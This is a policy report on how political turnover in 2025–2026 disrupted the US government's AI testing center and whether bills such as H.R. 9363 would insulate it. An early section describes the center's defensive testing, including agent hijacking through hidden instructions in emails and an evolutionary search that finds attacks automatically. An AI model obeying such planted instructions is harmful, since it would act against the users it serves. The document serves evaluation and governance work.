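# Proposals to insulate government AI technical capacity from political turnover

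## What the US testing center does and how politics has disrupted it

Since 2023, several governments have set up small teams of engineers and scientists who test the most capable AI systems and tell officials what those systems can do. The American team is part of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, still its best-known name) in June 2025, and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

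A small testing team is easy to disrupt. It can lose its leader, staff, funding, mission or freedom to publish when a new president or cabinet secretary takes over, or when priorities shift within an administration. Lawmakers and policy researchers have therefore proposed ways to insulate such teams, meaning legal or organizational measures that make a government body's work harder for new or hostile political leaders to stop or redirect. These include a founding statute, protected funding and hiring, a home in the national laboratories, a leader with a fixed term, a security mandate that both parties support, and testing capacity outside the executive branch. How much each would help depends on the testing team's makeup, its legal footing and the problems it has had so far.

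### What a testing team consists of

CAISI mainly evaluates AI models, running structured tests to find out what a model can do, how it fails and whether its safeguards hold. One labor-intensive project measured how often agent hijacking succeeds. In this attack, someone hides an instruction in an email or other content, and an AI agent (a model that operates software on a user's behalf) reads the instruction and obeys it. The staff built a replica of an office software suite from scratch, had language models generate thousands of realistic user files to fill it, and ran their experiments inside it. They released initial results in January 2025, according to slides presented in March by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory and CAISI's parent body. The staff then built a system that finds attacks automatically through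 an evolutionary search, which keeps the attacks that work best and varies them. The system measures how much searching it takes to break each model. They built it because a fixed list of known attacks tends to make a model look more robust than it is against an opponent who adapts.

Tests like these need people with unusual combinations of skills. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* lists six teams, covering agent security, measurement in real-world settings, chemistry and biology, cyber, the assessment of frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) and partnerships. The staff include software engineers, biological security experts and measurement scientists. The offices are in Washington and downtown San Francisco, and every employee must be a US citizen. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, described the center as small but widely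 thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. Most such people could work for an AI company instead, so the center can lose staff during a year of upheaval even without dismissals.

The staff also need tools and the computing power to run them. A single agent test can involve many long runs of an expensive model, and comparing several models multiplies the cost. One of the frontier assessment team's standing jobs is to build infrastructure for large, fast evaluations. This infrastructure survives staff turnover better than the rest of the center's capacity because code and test data stay behind, but a test environment soon loses its value if nobody updates it for newer models.

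When a developer publishes a model's weights, the files that make up the trained model, anyone can download and test it, so CAISI can evaluate Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek's without the maker's consent. The leading American models are mostly closed, and CAISI depends on voluntary agreements to test them before release. According to NIST's slides, CAISI's memoranda of understanding provide for privileged access to models before and after release and confidential sharing of the results. They also waive the companies' terms of service so that government testers may try to break the safeguards. Under separate research and data agreements, outside evaluators such as METR and SecureBio give the center private benchmarks. NIST announced in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with frontier developers, some of them on models that were still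 unreleased.

Testers need classified information to judge some risks. For example, whether a model gives real help toward a chemical weapon depends on which steps of the process are hard, and the government classifies much of that knowledge. Testers therefore need security clearances or partners who hold them. CAISI's own remit covers unclassified evaluations, and it relies on partners for the rest. It chairs a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which includes the defense, energy and homeland security departments, the National Institutes of Health and the National Security Agency. Ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories took part from the beginning, according to NIST.

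A testing team also needs a leader who can present its findings to decision-makers, and CAISI has been weak in this respect. In 2026 the administration put export controls on two models from the AI company Anthropic, Mythos and Fable, amid concern about their use in cyberattacks. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, Transformer reported, and its director at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly had a briefing on what the model could do. Yet Politico named seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos, and none were from CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little influence on the outcome. No law requires the government or companies to listen to CAISI, so its influence in such disputes depends on its leader's standing.

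### Where a US body gets its existence, money and head

Congress can create a US federal body or order its work by statute, and the executive cannot then lawfully abolish it alone. This is called statutory authorization, or often "codifying" when the body already exists. A cabinet secretary can also set up a unit by department order, using general powers over the department, but a later secretary can rename, redirect or dissolve it the same way.

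The Commerce Department created CAISI in November 2023 at the direction of President Joe Biden (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The center exists by department order, and no statute lists its duties, which range from managing the voluntary agreements to testing foreign models. Its parent agency, NIST, has had a statutory basis since 1901, when Congress founded it under another name. Abolishing NIST would therefore require an act of Congress, but abolishing CAISI would not.

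An authorization only permits spending, while the money comes from an appropriation, a law that Congress usually passes every year. Congress can pass either one without the other. A draft House bill would authorize $100 million for CAISI, but the center would receive none of it until Congress also appropriated the money. Congress already appropriates about $10 million a year for the center, although no statute sets out its purpose.

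The head of a federal body may be a political appointee or a career official. The current leadership chooses political appointees and can ordinarily dismiss them at will. Career officials join through the civil service, stay on when administrations change and normally have some protection against dismissal. For many senior posts, the president's choice also needs the Senate's consent. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became director of NIST in the summer of 2026 after Senate confirmation (NIST, 2026). The head of CAISI is one level lower. The Commerce Department fills that post without a Senate vote, and it can also leave the post empty and let an official with another job act as head.

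### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

Under Biden, the institute's stated aim was to lead American efforts on AI safety and trust, including the evaluation of advanced models. Its relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic date from that period. Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 with a very different view of AI policy, but he did not close the institute.

The Trump administration kept the institute but changed its name and mission. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in June 2025 that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in a statement listed on the Commerce Department's *AI Safety Institute* page. Lutnick complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards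 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center is now industry's primary point of contact in government for testing. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, assesses the systems of foreign adversaries, and represents the United States abroad against what the administration regards as burdensome foreign regulation.

Much of the daily work continued regardless. In March 2026 CAISI still chaired the TRAINS taskforce and was extending the hijacking research begun under its old name. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants to write the center into law, told a House hearing that it had performed many of the same functions under both administrations. He called it "unhealthy" for every administration to start a new agency. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, agreed at the same hearing that codifying CAISI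 was an important part of the administration's agenda, but he wanted the center to concentrate on technical standards, MeriTalk reported. At that point the center had continued through a change of president, though with a narrower and more industry-friendly remit.

The same administration later caused the worst disruption. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the center. Burns was out within days, though accounts differ on how it happened. A Commerce official told The Daily Signal, the conservative news site that published Mitchell's article, that the department had decided to move in a different direction. The site reported that the department picked someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring formalities. Transformer reported that the White House stepped in and removed Burns four days into the job,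 in part out of antipathy toward Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology and which the defense secretary had declared a supply-chain risk. The second account explains the timing better, and an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also said that Burns was hired and fired within days. The difference matters less for the question of insulation, because on either account officials reversed the appointment almost at once and no rule required them to show cause.

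The replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. According to a later report, Lutnick invited two White House officials, Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the center that same month. The White House may therefore have helped run CAISI from the spring, well before outsiders knew.

On May 5 the government announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change from the administration's earlier emphasis on innovation without guardrails. By about a week later, the Commerce Department had removed the details from its website. The page first showed an error message and later redirected to the center's home page, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test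 details deleted from US government website* (2026). The department gave no explanation, and nothing suggests that the agreements had ended.

In June, administration officials, including Cairncross, told the center to stop publishing its reviews of AI models, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, but the center kept testing.

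On July 20 the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was resigning after about three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the department expected to name a successor within weeks, and that a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary. Raman, who had taken office at NIST only on June 30, became acting director of CAISI on top of his main job. In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition from China, wrote to Lutnick to demand reasons. Khanna (2026) treated the departures of both Burns and Fall as White House ousters. The evidence for this is good for Burns but much weaker for Fall, whose exit the department presented as planned. If the department did plan it, though, it had put a temporary director in charge during a busy spring and had no permanent successor ready when Fall left.

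The center's third name followed a presidential order. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an executive order on September 29 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in government usage. NIST updated the center's careers page the next day, and it now uses "SI" in place of "AI." The name change looks mostly cosmetic. More significantly, the same page lists each of the six teams as "not hiring at this time."

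On October 12 the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and a wish to bring the center's leaders closer to the people who decide AI policy. According to a senior Commerce official cited in the report, Lutnick had made his offer of co-management six months earlier. Reuters relayed the story in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) but could not immediately reach the White House or the department for comment.

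On November 8, the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously because they feared consequences for people still at the center. This is compatible with the earlier report of a plan to move three people, but the scope of the informal request is unclear. Neither report establishes that a formal transfer has occurred, and CAISI officially remains a research unit under the NIST director.

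People disagree about whether the new arrangement is harmful. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings in deference to the AI industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The Mythos episode gives them some support, because the center had the technical knowledge but had no part in the decision-making. However, because the line of reporting is informal, outsiders cannot tell which instructions came through it. The arrangement also depends on particular people. On November 20, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say* that the Pentagon's chief information officer would replace Cairncross, one of the two officials who were to supervise the CAISI staff. Cairncross had lost his job less than six weeks after the plan was first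 reported.

### The seven losses

A testing body can lose capacity in seven ways. Four have happened at CAISI since 2025: removal of its head, loss or reassignment of its staff, a rewritten mission, and a halt on publishing. Examples of the other three, which are closure, a budget cut, and loss of access to companies' models, have to come from neighboring agencies.

CAISI remains open, and there are no reports of a cut to its appropriation. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that defends government networks and critical infrastructure, has fared worse. The administration has reduced its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, and the latest White House budget proposal would cut a further $700 million, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. CISA lost these staff even though it is far larger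 than CAISI and has a founding statute, which CAISI lacks.

Loss of access is harder to establish. Deleting the web page in May 2026 hid the agreements from the public but may not have changed them. The NSA offers a clear case. According to two people familiar with the matter cited in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), parts of the agency lost the use of Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026 after the administration restricted the model's export, though the agency may have kept earlier versions under other arrangements. The government cut off its own analysts as a side effect of the export restriction. CAISI could also lose access if a company declined to cooperate, because its agreements are voluntary. That would hinder its testing of closed American models, but it could still examine Chinese models that anyone can download.

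| Loss | What it means | Dated example | Political setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | The government abolishes the body | None at CAISI | The center survived the 2025 change of president |
| Budget cut | The body has less money for the same work | None reported at CAISI; the White House has proposed one for CISA | Within one administration |
| Removal of its head | The leadership dismisses or replaces the director | April 2026: Burns, after four days | Within one administration |
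| Loss or reassignment of staff | Experts leave, or answer to someone else | October 2026: plan to move three senior officials to the White House | Within one administration |
| Rewritten mission | The body keeps its staff but receives a different task | June 2025: the AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI | Change of president |
| Halt on publishing | Testing continues and the public no longer sees the results | June 2026: instruction to stop publishing model reviews | Within one administration |
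| Loss of access | Testers can no longer use the models they need to test | June 2026: parts of the NSA lose Mythos 5 | Within one administration |

The publishing halt has not been total. CAISI later posted an assessment of a Chinese model released on June 16, and in the autumn it was still publishing draft guidance for public comment. Staff losses are the least well documented. The Associated Press mentioned departures without giving a number, and a hiring pause on all six teams could mean either that the center is full or that it cannot replace the people who leave.

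These losses also make one another worse. A center with an acting head has nobody whose main job is to resist a transfer of its staff. Researchers who cannot publish have another reason to leave. Companies may be more cautious about what they share after seeing the government drop a director because of where the director used to work.

The last column of the table matters most for choosing how to insulate the center. The change of president led to the June 2025 rewriting of the mission, as a new administration took over an institute its predecessor had founded. Burns's removal, the publishing halt, Fall's resignation and the plan to move staff all came in 2026, under the same president and commerce secretary. They resulted from pressures that arose in the course of governing, including the quarrel with Anthropic and the contest between the White House and the Commerce Department over who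 should run model testing. A law freezing the center's mission, leadership and publication policy for the first year of every new presidency would have delayed the 2025 rewriting until January 2026 and expired about three months before the Commerce Department dropped Burns.

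## Writing an AI testing institute into law

A founding statute has the broadest support in Congress of any remedy for CAISI's weak legal footing. Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) has advanced furthest. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 in late June 2026. The bill would firmly establish the center in law, but it would do much less about disruptions like those of 2026, because the officials who caused them would still control the director's tenure, the publication of results and the movement of staff.

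### H.R. 9363 clause by clause

At the committee meeting, Obernolte replaced his original text with the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), and members then added three short amendments. The bill would require the commerce secretary to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST within 60 days of enactment. Only Congress could repeal that requirement or move the center out of NIST, and the requirement is unconditional. A competing House bill, reproduced on the tracking site Bill Sponsor, would require NIST to create the center only "subject to the availability of appropriations," so NIST would not have to have one in a year without funding.

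H.R. 9363 would allow, but not require, the secretary to study whether the center should move to another agency of the Commerce Department or become an agency itself. The secretary would have to send any such study to the House Science and Senate Commerce committees within 30 days, and Congress would still have to pass a law before the center could move.

The director's required duties include evaluating AI systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries, a category that covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The director must also set up a process for companies to sign voluntary testing agreements, help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards, and track how American and foreign capabilities compare. The bill also requires the director to improve defenses against seven kinds of attack on AI systems, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards)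 and model extraction (copying a model by studying its answers). It sets no minimum for any of this work, so a director could arguably meet the evaluation requirement by testing one American and one Chinese model a year.

Several duties apply only to "covered" AI systems, a term the bill leaves to be defined later. The under secretary who heads NIST, acting through the center's director, would have 180 days to publish a definition, in coordination with the White House science office, the director of national intelligence and the head of CISA. A narrow definition would shrink the voluntary testing program, and a missed deadline would leave it with no defined set of systems to test. The center could still test any other system its director considers relevant.

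The secretary would appoint the director within three months of enactment. The director would need only enough experience to advise and lead. The bill sets no term, requires no Senate vote and lists no grounds for dismissal, so the secretary could ordinarily dismiss the director at will. The deadline covers only the first appointment, so a later vacancy could last indefinitely.

One clause would require the White House to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy that it convened, whereas CAISI has been absent from decisions such as the White House response to Anthropic's Mythos model. The director could also send assessments to the National Security Council and the White House science office without going through the commerce secretary.

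The director "may" make evaluations public "as the Director determines appropriate." Stricter rules cover information that a company provides to the center. It would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, the center could not publish it without the company's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate a related activity of that company. Without these limits, a company that expected its test results to lead to regulation could refuse to sign a testing agreement.

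A drawback of the limits is that they leave unclear whether a test result counts as information the company provided. The company provides its documents and access to its model, but the center produces the finding. If government lawyers decided that results do count, the center would need OpenAI's or Anthropic's permission to publish an unfavorable evaluation of a closed model. It could still publish freely on a Chinese open-weight model, because the developer would not have provided anything to the center.

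The director would have no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority. The secretary would report to the two committees every year, within 90 days of the president's budget, on the center's finances, goals, consultations and staffing gaps, and on new AI capabilities that affect national security. The report would not have to list the evaluations that the center has completed or withheld.

Obernolte's substitute changed the substance of the bill, although the House Science Committee's summary of the meeting described the changes as conforming and technical. The bill as introduced, the U.S. House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), required the director to publish the standards, guidelines and best practices that the center helped to develop. The substitute drops that duty, but NIST's laboratories may well publish such documents anyway. The introduced bill also left the definition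 of covered systems to the under secretary and the director, with no role for the White House or the intelligence agencies. The substitute adds a rule that the center's publications go through NIST's internal review as far as the director finds practicable. Such a review catches errors, but it also lets a reluctant department hold up a report.

The three amendments widened the technical scope. The House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), from Illinois Democrat Bill Foster, extends the standards work to AI agents. Valerie Foushee's amendment adds testing that makes AI systems easier to explain and interpret. George Whitesides's adds autonomous AI research to the subjects of the voluntary evaluations, where the center considers it practicable and appropriate.

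The bill still contains drafting errors. It calls the new body the Center for AI Security and Innovation, but the center's entry in the 2020 act's table of contents reads "Center for AI Standards and Innovation."

### Two other texts

In early June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much larger draft, the U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would create the same center, under CAISI's 2025 name, and also covers company transparency, private audits and state law. In February, Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, had introduced S. 3952, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

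| | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act draft | S. 3952 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Inside NIST | No agency named | Inside NIST |
| Head | Director appointed by the secretary, no term | Director appointed by the secretary, no term | No separate post; NIST's director is responsible |
| Publication of results | Director "may" publish evaluations | Director must publish periodic summaries of audit findings | NIST's director "may" release aggregated data |
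| Company information | No disclosure without consent, no use in regulation | Same | Only the company and the center may see confidential content |
| End date | Five years after enactment | Three years after enactment | None for the center; seven years for a separate testing program |

The Great American draft would give the center the most duties, 27 in all, from licensing private auditors to keeping a list of occupations that need AI training. Developers would have to report serious safety incidents to the center within 15 days of discovery, so some of its information would no longer depend on voluntary reporting. The center would have to publish summaries of audit findings, but at no fixed interval, and the director could redact whatever trade secrets, national security or public safety required. The draft is also looser than H.R. 9363 on the center's location. It requires the secretary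 to establish the center but not to put it in NIST, so a secretary could place it elsewhere in the department without asking Congress.

S. 3952 is closest to the standards-focused center that Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wants. Under the bill, the center's mission would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. The center would also assess systems itself, using public or volunteered information, and would consult a consortium of companies, academics and civil society groups at least quarterly. A separate program, run by NIST and the Energy Department, would use the national laboratories to test models.

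The Senate bill sets no end date for the center, which makes it the most durable of the three. It doesn't provide for a director, so NIST's director could run the center directly or appoint and replace someone else at will. Its rule on confidential content is stricter than the House version's in one useful respect, because only the center and the company could see the content, and a White House official would have no right to read it.

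The sponsors have already adjusted these bills to changes in administration. According to the Office of Sen. Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), the new version reflects Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department's rebranding of the center. In the House, a 2024 bill included the "safety" of AI systems in its purpose, but the purposes clause of H.R. 9363 omits the word. A statute can keep a mission stable only after it passes, and the missions proposed in 2026 had already changed with the presidency.

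### How far the bills had come by December 2026

None of the three had become law by early December. H.R. 9363 appears not to have moved since the committee vote. PolicyRisk's *AI Security and Innovation Act*, a page on a bill-tracking site, still listed it as in committee in late August, and nothing since then suggests a vote by the full House. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that Obernolte withdrew his amendments on funding and expert hiring because the right numbers were not yet known, and that he spoke of settling the funding when the bill was ready for the floor. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he wanted to authorize CAISI without endangering the bill's further progress.

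The bill will lapse if it isn't enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027. The office of Rep. Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said it hoped the House would act before then. The same committee approved a similar bill in September 2024, with endorsements from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (House Science Committee, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act*, 2024), but that bill never became law. Industry support and a committee vote are apparently not enough to get a small agency bill onto a crowded calendar.

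In July, lawmakers split the provisions on audits and company transparency out of the Great American draft and introduced them as the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In late August, a Democratic member was still pressing for a committee vote on that bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

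The annual defense authorization bill is the obvious alternative vehicle, since Congress passes one nearly every year and often attaches unrelated measures. The 2020 act that H.R. 9363 would amend became law this way, as part of the fiscal 2021 defense bill. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the fiscal 2027 bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). It is unclear whether either version addresses CAISI. Dozens of amendments came up on the House floor, on subjects ranging from helicopter upgrades to data centers in orbit (House Republican Cloakroom, *H.R. 8800*), and negotiators can add provisions late in the process.

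### What a sunset clause does

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless Congress renews it. Expiry would probably not close CAISI, because the secretary could keep it open by department order, which is its legal basis now. But the center would lose its guaranteed place in White House deliberations and its protected location inside NIST.

The length of the sunset clause determines which president is in office when the law comes up for renewal. If Congress enacted H.R. 9363 at the end of 2026, the law would last until the end of 2031, almost three years into the presidential term that begins in January 2029. The Great American draft lasts three years, so if enacted at the same time it would expire at the end of 2029, less than a year after a new president took office. That is a poor time to seek renewal, because the new administration would have had time to form a view of its predecessor's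 agency but little time to come to depend on it. The testing center might also spend several months of the three years getting started, because the draft allows 60 days to establish it and another three months to appoint a director.

The funding clause in H.R. 9363 runs through fiscal year 2032, but if the bill became law in December 2026, it would expire about two months into that fiscal year.

A law that needs renewal can end up being extended for only months at a time. In 2026 Congress was doing this with a law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. A stopgap funding bill moved the law's expiry to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). By November, banks, utilities and other industries were asking Congress to use the defense bill to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta,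 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The law still depends on short extensions despite its powerful beneficiaries, and a testing center has fewer supporters.

The comparison also shows a gap in H.R. 9363. Its confidentiality rules are in the section that expires, and no clause preserves them for information companies have already shared. A company that shared test data in the fourth year could not be sure the data would still be exempt from disclosure in the sixth. Companies would likely share less as the expiration date approached.

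The argument for a sunset clause is that AI changes quickly and Congress rarely revisits old statutes without a deadline. Members who doubt the center's value may also vote for a trial even if they would oppose a permanent body. A five-year sunset is a reasonable concession to win those votes, but three years is too short to insulate the center from political turnover.

### The bill against CAISI's record

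If Congress had enacted the June 2026 text of H.R. 9363 on January 1, 2025, and officials had complied with it, the secretary would have had until early March to establish the center and until April 1 to appoint a director. The definition of covered systems would have been due on June 30. Trump took office on January 20, so his administration would have made the appointment and written the definition.

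Under the bill, changing the institute's legal name to CAISI in June 2025 would have required an act of Congress, though officials could have used the new name on a website. The bill would have done less to prevent the new mission, because the duties it lists include the security testing and assessments of foreign systems that the mission put first. It also sets no minimums, so the secretary could have reduced the other duties to a token effort. A bill passed in January 2025 would more likely have resembled the 2024 version, which included safety in its purpose, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would have had more trouble reconciling his new mission with that text.

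The bill would have allowed the removal of Collin Burns in April 2026. The secretary appoints the director and nothing limits dismissal, so the secretary could have removed him whether the decision came from the Commerce Department or the White House. The bill would have made it slightly harder for Lutnick to bring in Kratsios and Sean Cairncross to help manage the center, because neither White House official could have exercised the director's duties. But the bill requires the director to consult Kratsios's office, and a director who can be dismissed at any time will usually follow the advice of people who can arrange the dismissal.

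Under the bill, deleting details of the testing agreements from the department's website in May would still have been lawful. The bill would have required a process for making such agreements, but it would not have required the department to disclose their contents or even their existence.

The publishing halt of June 2026 is the most instructive case. On paper, the director alone decides whether to publish. An instruction from Cairncross would have had no legal force, and Chris Fall, the director at the time, could have refused it, but he would have been doing so two months after the department had dropped his predecessor within days. If he had complied, he would have been determining that publication was not appropriate, which the clause permits, and nobody outside could have proved otherwise.

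The Mythos episode would have gone differently, at least in form. Leaving the center out of the White House's response would have broken the law if that response counted as an interagency process on AI policy. A formal meeting of several departments would have qualified, but a round of telephone calls between seven officials might not. Another clause would have limited the center's influence. The export controls on Anthropic's models regulated the company's activity, so on a plain reading officials could not have based them on information that Anthropic had given to CAISI. The director would have had a seat at the meeting but also a legal reason to withhold some of the most relevant evidence.

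Under the bill, Fall's departure in July would have been lawful whether he resigned or was fired, and so would the decision to have NIST's director, Arvind Raman, run the center in addition to his existing job. The hiring pause on all six teams would also have been lawful, since the secretary appoints staff as the secretary finds necessary. The bill fixes the center's location, so moving all of it to the White House would have required legislation. But nothing in the bill stops the department from lending the White House the three senior officials who run the center, as the October plan proposed.

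The bill would have protected the institute most firmly against closure, which nobody attempted. The institute's other clear gain would have been a seat in White House discussions. The secretary and the White House would have kept nearly as much freedom over leadership, staffing and publication as they had without the bill.

### Changing "may" to "shall"

The wording of a single clause can change several of these results. Federal courts can order an agency to take a specific action that a statute requires, but they are much less willing to second-guess a choice that a statute leaves to an official. The obvious fix is therefore to replace "may" with "shall" in the publishing clause.

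That change alone would do nothing, because the clause would then require the director to publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate," and a director who found none of them appropriate would be complying. Congress would also have to delete those words to make the duty binding. Even then the duty would have no deadline, and an official could say for a long time that a report was still under review.

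If the law had required the director to publish each evaluation within 60 days of completing it, the June 2026 instruction would have become unlawful once the first finished evaluation went unpublished past that deadline. An administration could still have left evaluations formally unfinished, so it would be safer to count the days from the start of testing or from the model's public release. The clause would also need an exception for results that would help attackers, letting the director withhold those details from the public and send the full version to Congress. The company-consent rule would need a sentence clarifying that it covers a company's own data but not the center's findings.

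A reporting deadline is weaker but easier to pass, and it would not change who decides what to publish. Congress could require the annual report to list the evaluations completed that year, with a reason for each one withheld. If the president sent the next budget in early February 2027, the report would be due in early May, and Congress would officially learn of the June 2026 halt about eleven months after it began. A requirement to notify the two committees within 15 days of any outside instruction to withhold results would have cut that delay to about two weeks. The Great American draft already gives companies 15 days to report safety incidents, and there is no evident reason government officials should need longer.

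Other events would have required different additions. None of the wording in this table is in the bill.

| Event | Added wording | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026: Burns removed | The secretary sends written reasons to both committees 30 days before removing a director | Burns stays until May, and the department has to commit itself to one explanation |
| May 2026: details of the testing agreements deleted | The director publishes the name of each company with an agreement, and the date | The department could remove the terms but not the list |
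| July 2026: Fall leaves | The three-month deadline restarts with every vacancy | The secretary must appoint a successor by about October 20 |
| October 2026: plan to move three officials | The department notifies both committees before it assigns center staff elsewhere | The move remains lawful, but Congress hears of it from the department before it happens |

Most of these additions use exposure to make an action slower or more embarrassing, and they depend on a committee that cares enough to ask questions. The publishing duty is stronger because it removes the choice to withhold results. It is also the addition that an administration, or a company with an unflattering result to hide, would fight hardest to keep out of the bill.

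### The case against codifying

The first problem is that statutory definitions become outdated. The Great American draft defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but a later training method could produce an equally dangerous model with less computing, which the law would not cover. Lists of threats can become outdated just as fast. The House committee had to add AI agents and autonomous AI research to H.R. 9363 days after the bill was introduced. The drafters respond by letting officials define the covered systems and update the definition as needed, and by letting the director take any other action necessary to the center's work. This keeps the law current but weakens the center's insulation, since whoever controls the definition controls much of the mission. A better compromise would be a minimum definition in the statute that officials could widen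 but not narrow.

Critics of a modest bill could also object that it would lock in a weak mandate, because Congress might regard the matter as settled for five years while testing stayed voluntary and publication optional. The 29–0 vote came partly from postponing the difficult questions, and a stronger text would have lost some of those votes. But strengthening a modest statute is easier than starting with none. The ban on regulation is narrower than it looks. It provides only that this section gives the director no regulatory authority, so a later law could grant it. The sunset would force a review in any case. Still, the objection is a good reason for supporters with limited influence to push for the publishing clause before the center's name or its list of duties.

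Preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws, is the most contentious part of the bargain. The Great American draft would combine a statutory center with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI model development (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Civil society, AI safety and labor groups objected, and one advocacy group called it "a generational mistake," Cybersecurity Dive reported. Democrats in Congress also criticized the preemption, while Republicans complained that the bill's regulation could hold back innovation. Critics fear that states would give up enforceable rules in exchange for a federal center that the commerce secretary could hollow out, and the worked example gives that fear some support. Defenders can answer that the draft would also subject developers to transparency rules, audits and civil penalties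 of up to $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately.

Congress can create a center without accepting this trade. H.R. 9363 and the center provisions of S. 3952 contain no preemption. Separating the issues gives members who mainly want preemption less reason to support the center, and a small bill is less likely to get time on the House schedule. Separation still looks worthwhile for insulating the center. A center created as half of a disputed bargain would have opponents from its first day, and each attempt to renew or repeal the preemption would reopen the center's statute to debate.

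The last objection comes from the White House, which in March 2026 opposed creating any new federal body to make rules for AI. This objection has little force against H.R. 9363, whose director would have no rulemaking power, or against S. 3952, which gives NIST's director no new enforcement authority. Kratsios himself favors codifying CAISI. The objection is stronger against the Great American draft, whose director would license auditors, set their qualifications, refer cases to the attorney general and set fees by formal rule. A president who opposed a new AI regulator could reasonably see that center as one. Obernolte chose to advance the center in its own bill without those powers, which removes the White House's stated reason for opposing it but also makes the center easier for companies to ignore.

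## How well statutes have protected agencies

Supporters of H.R. 9363 expect a center established by statute to outlast a hostile president. Political scientists have checked that expectation against half a century of American agencies, and the Trump administration tested it more harshly in 2025 and 2026. Statutes have made agencies harder to abolish but have done much less to protect their staff and daily work.

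### Why politicians insulate agencies

In his influential 1989 essay "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure," the political scientist Terry Moe argued that groups that win a policy know they may lose power at the next election. To keep opponents from quickly undoing the policy, they build protections into the agency that will carry it out. They write detailed statutes, give the agency's leaders fixed terms, cap the number of commissioners from one party, or place the agency outside the cabinet departments.

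Detailed statutory instructions that stop a future president from redirecting an agency also stop its own experts from changing course when their methods go out of date. Opponents also help design the agency, because most laws need some of their votes, and they have every reason to ask for a weak agency. "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective," Moe wrote, as quoted in the summary of *The politics of bureaucratic structure* on Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' notes. H.R. 9363 fits this pattern, since its voluntary testing and optional publishing both helped to win a unanimous committee vote.

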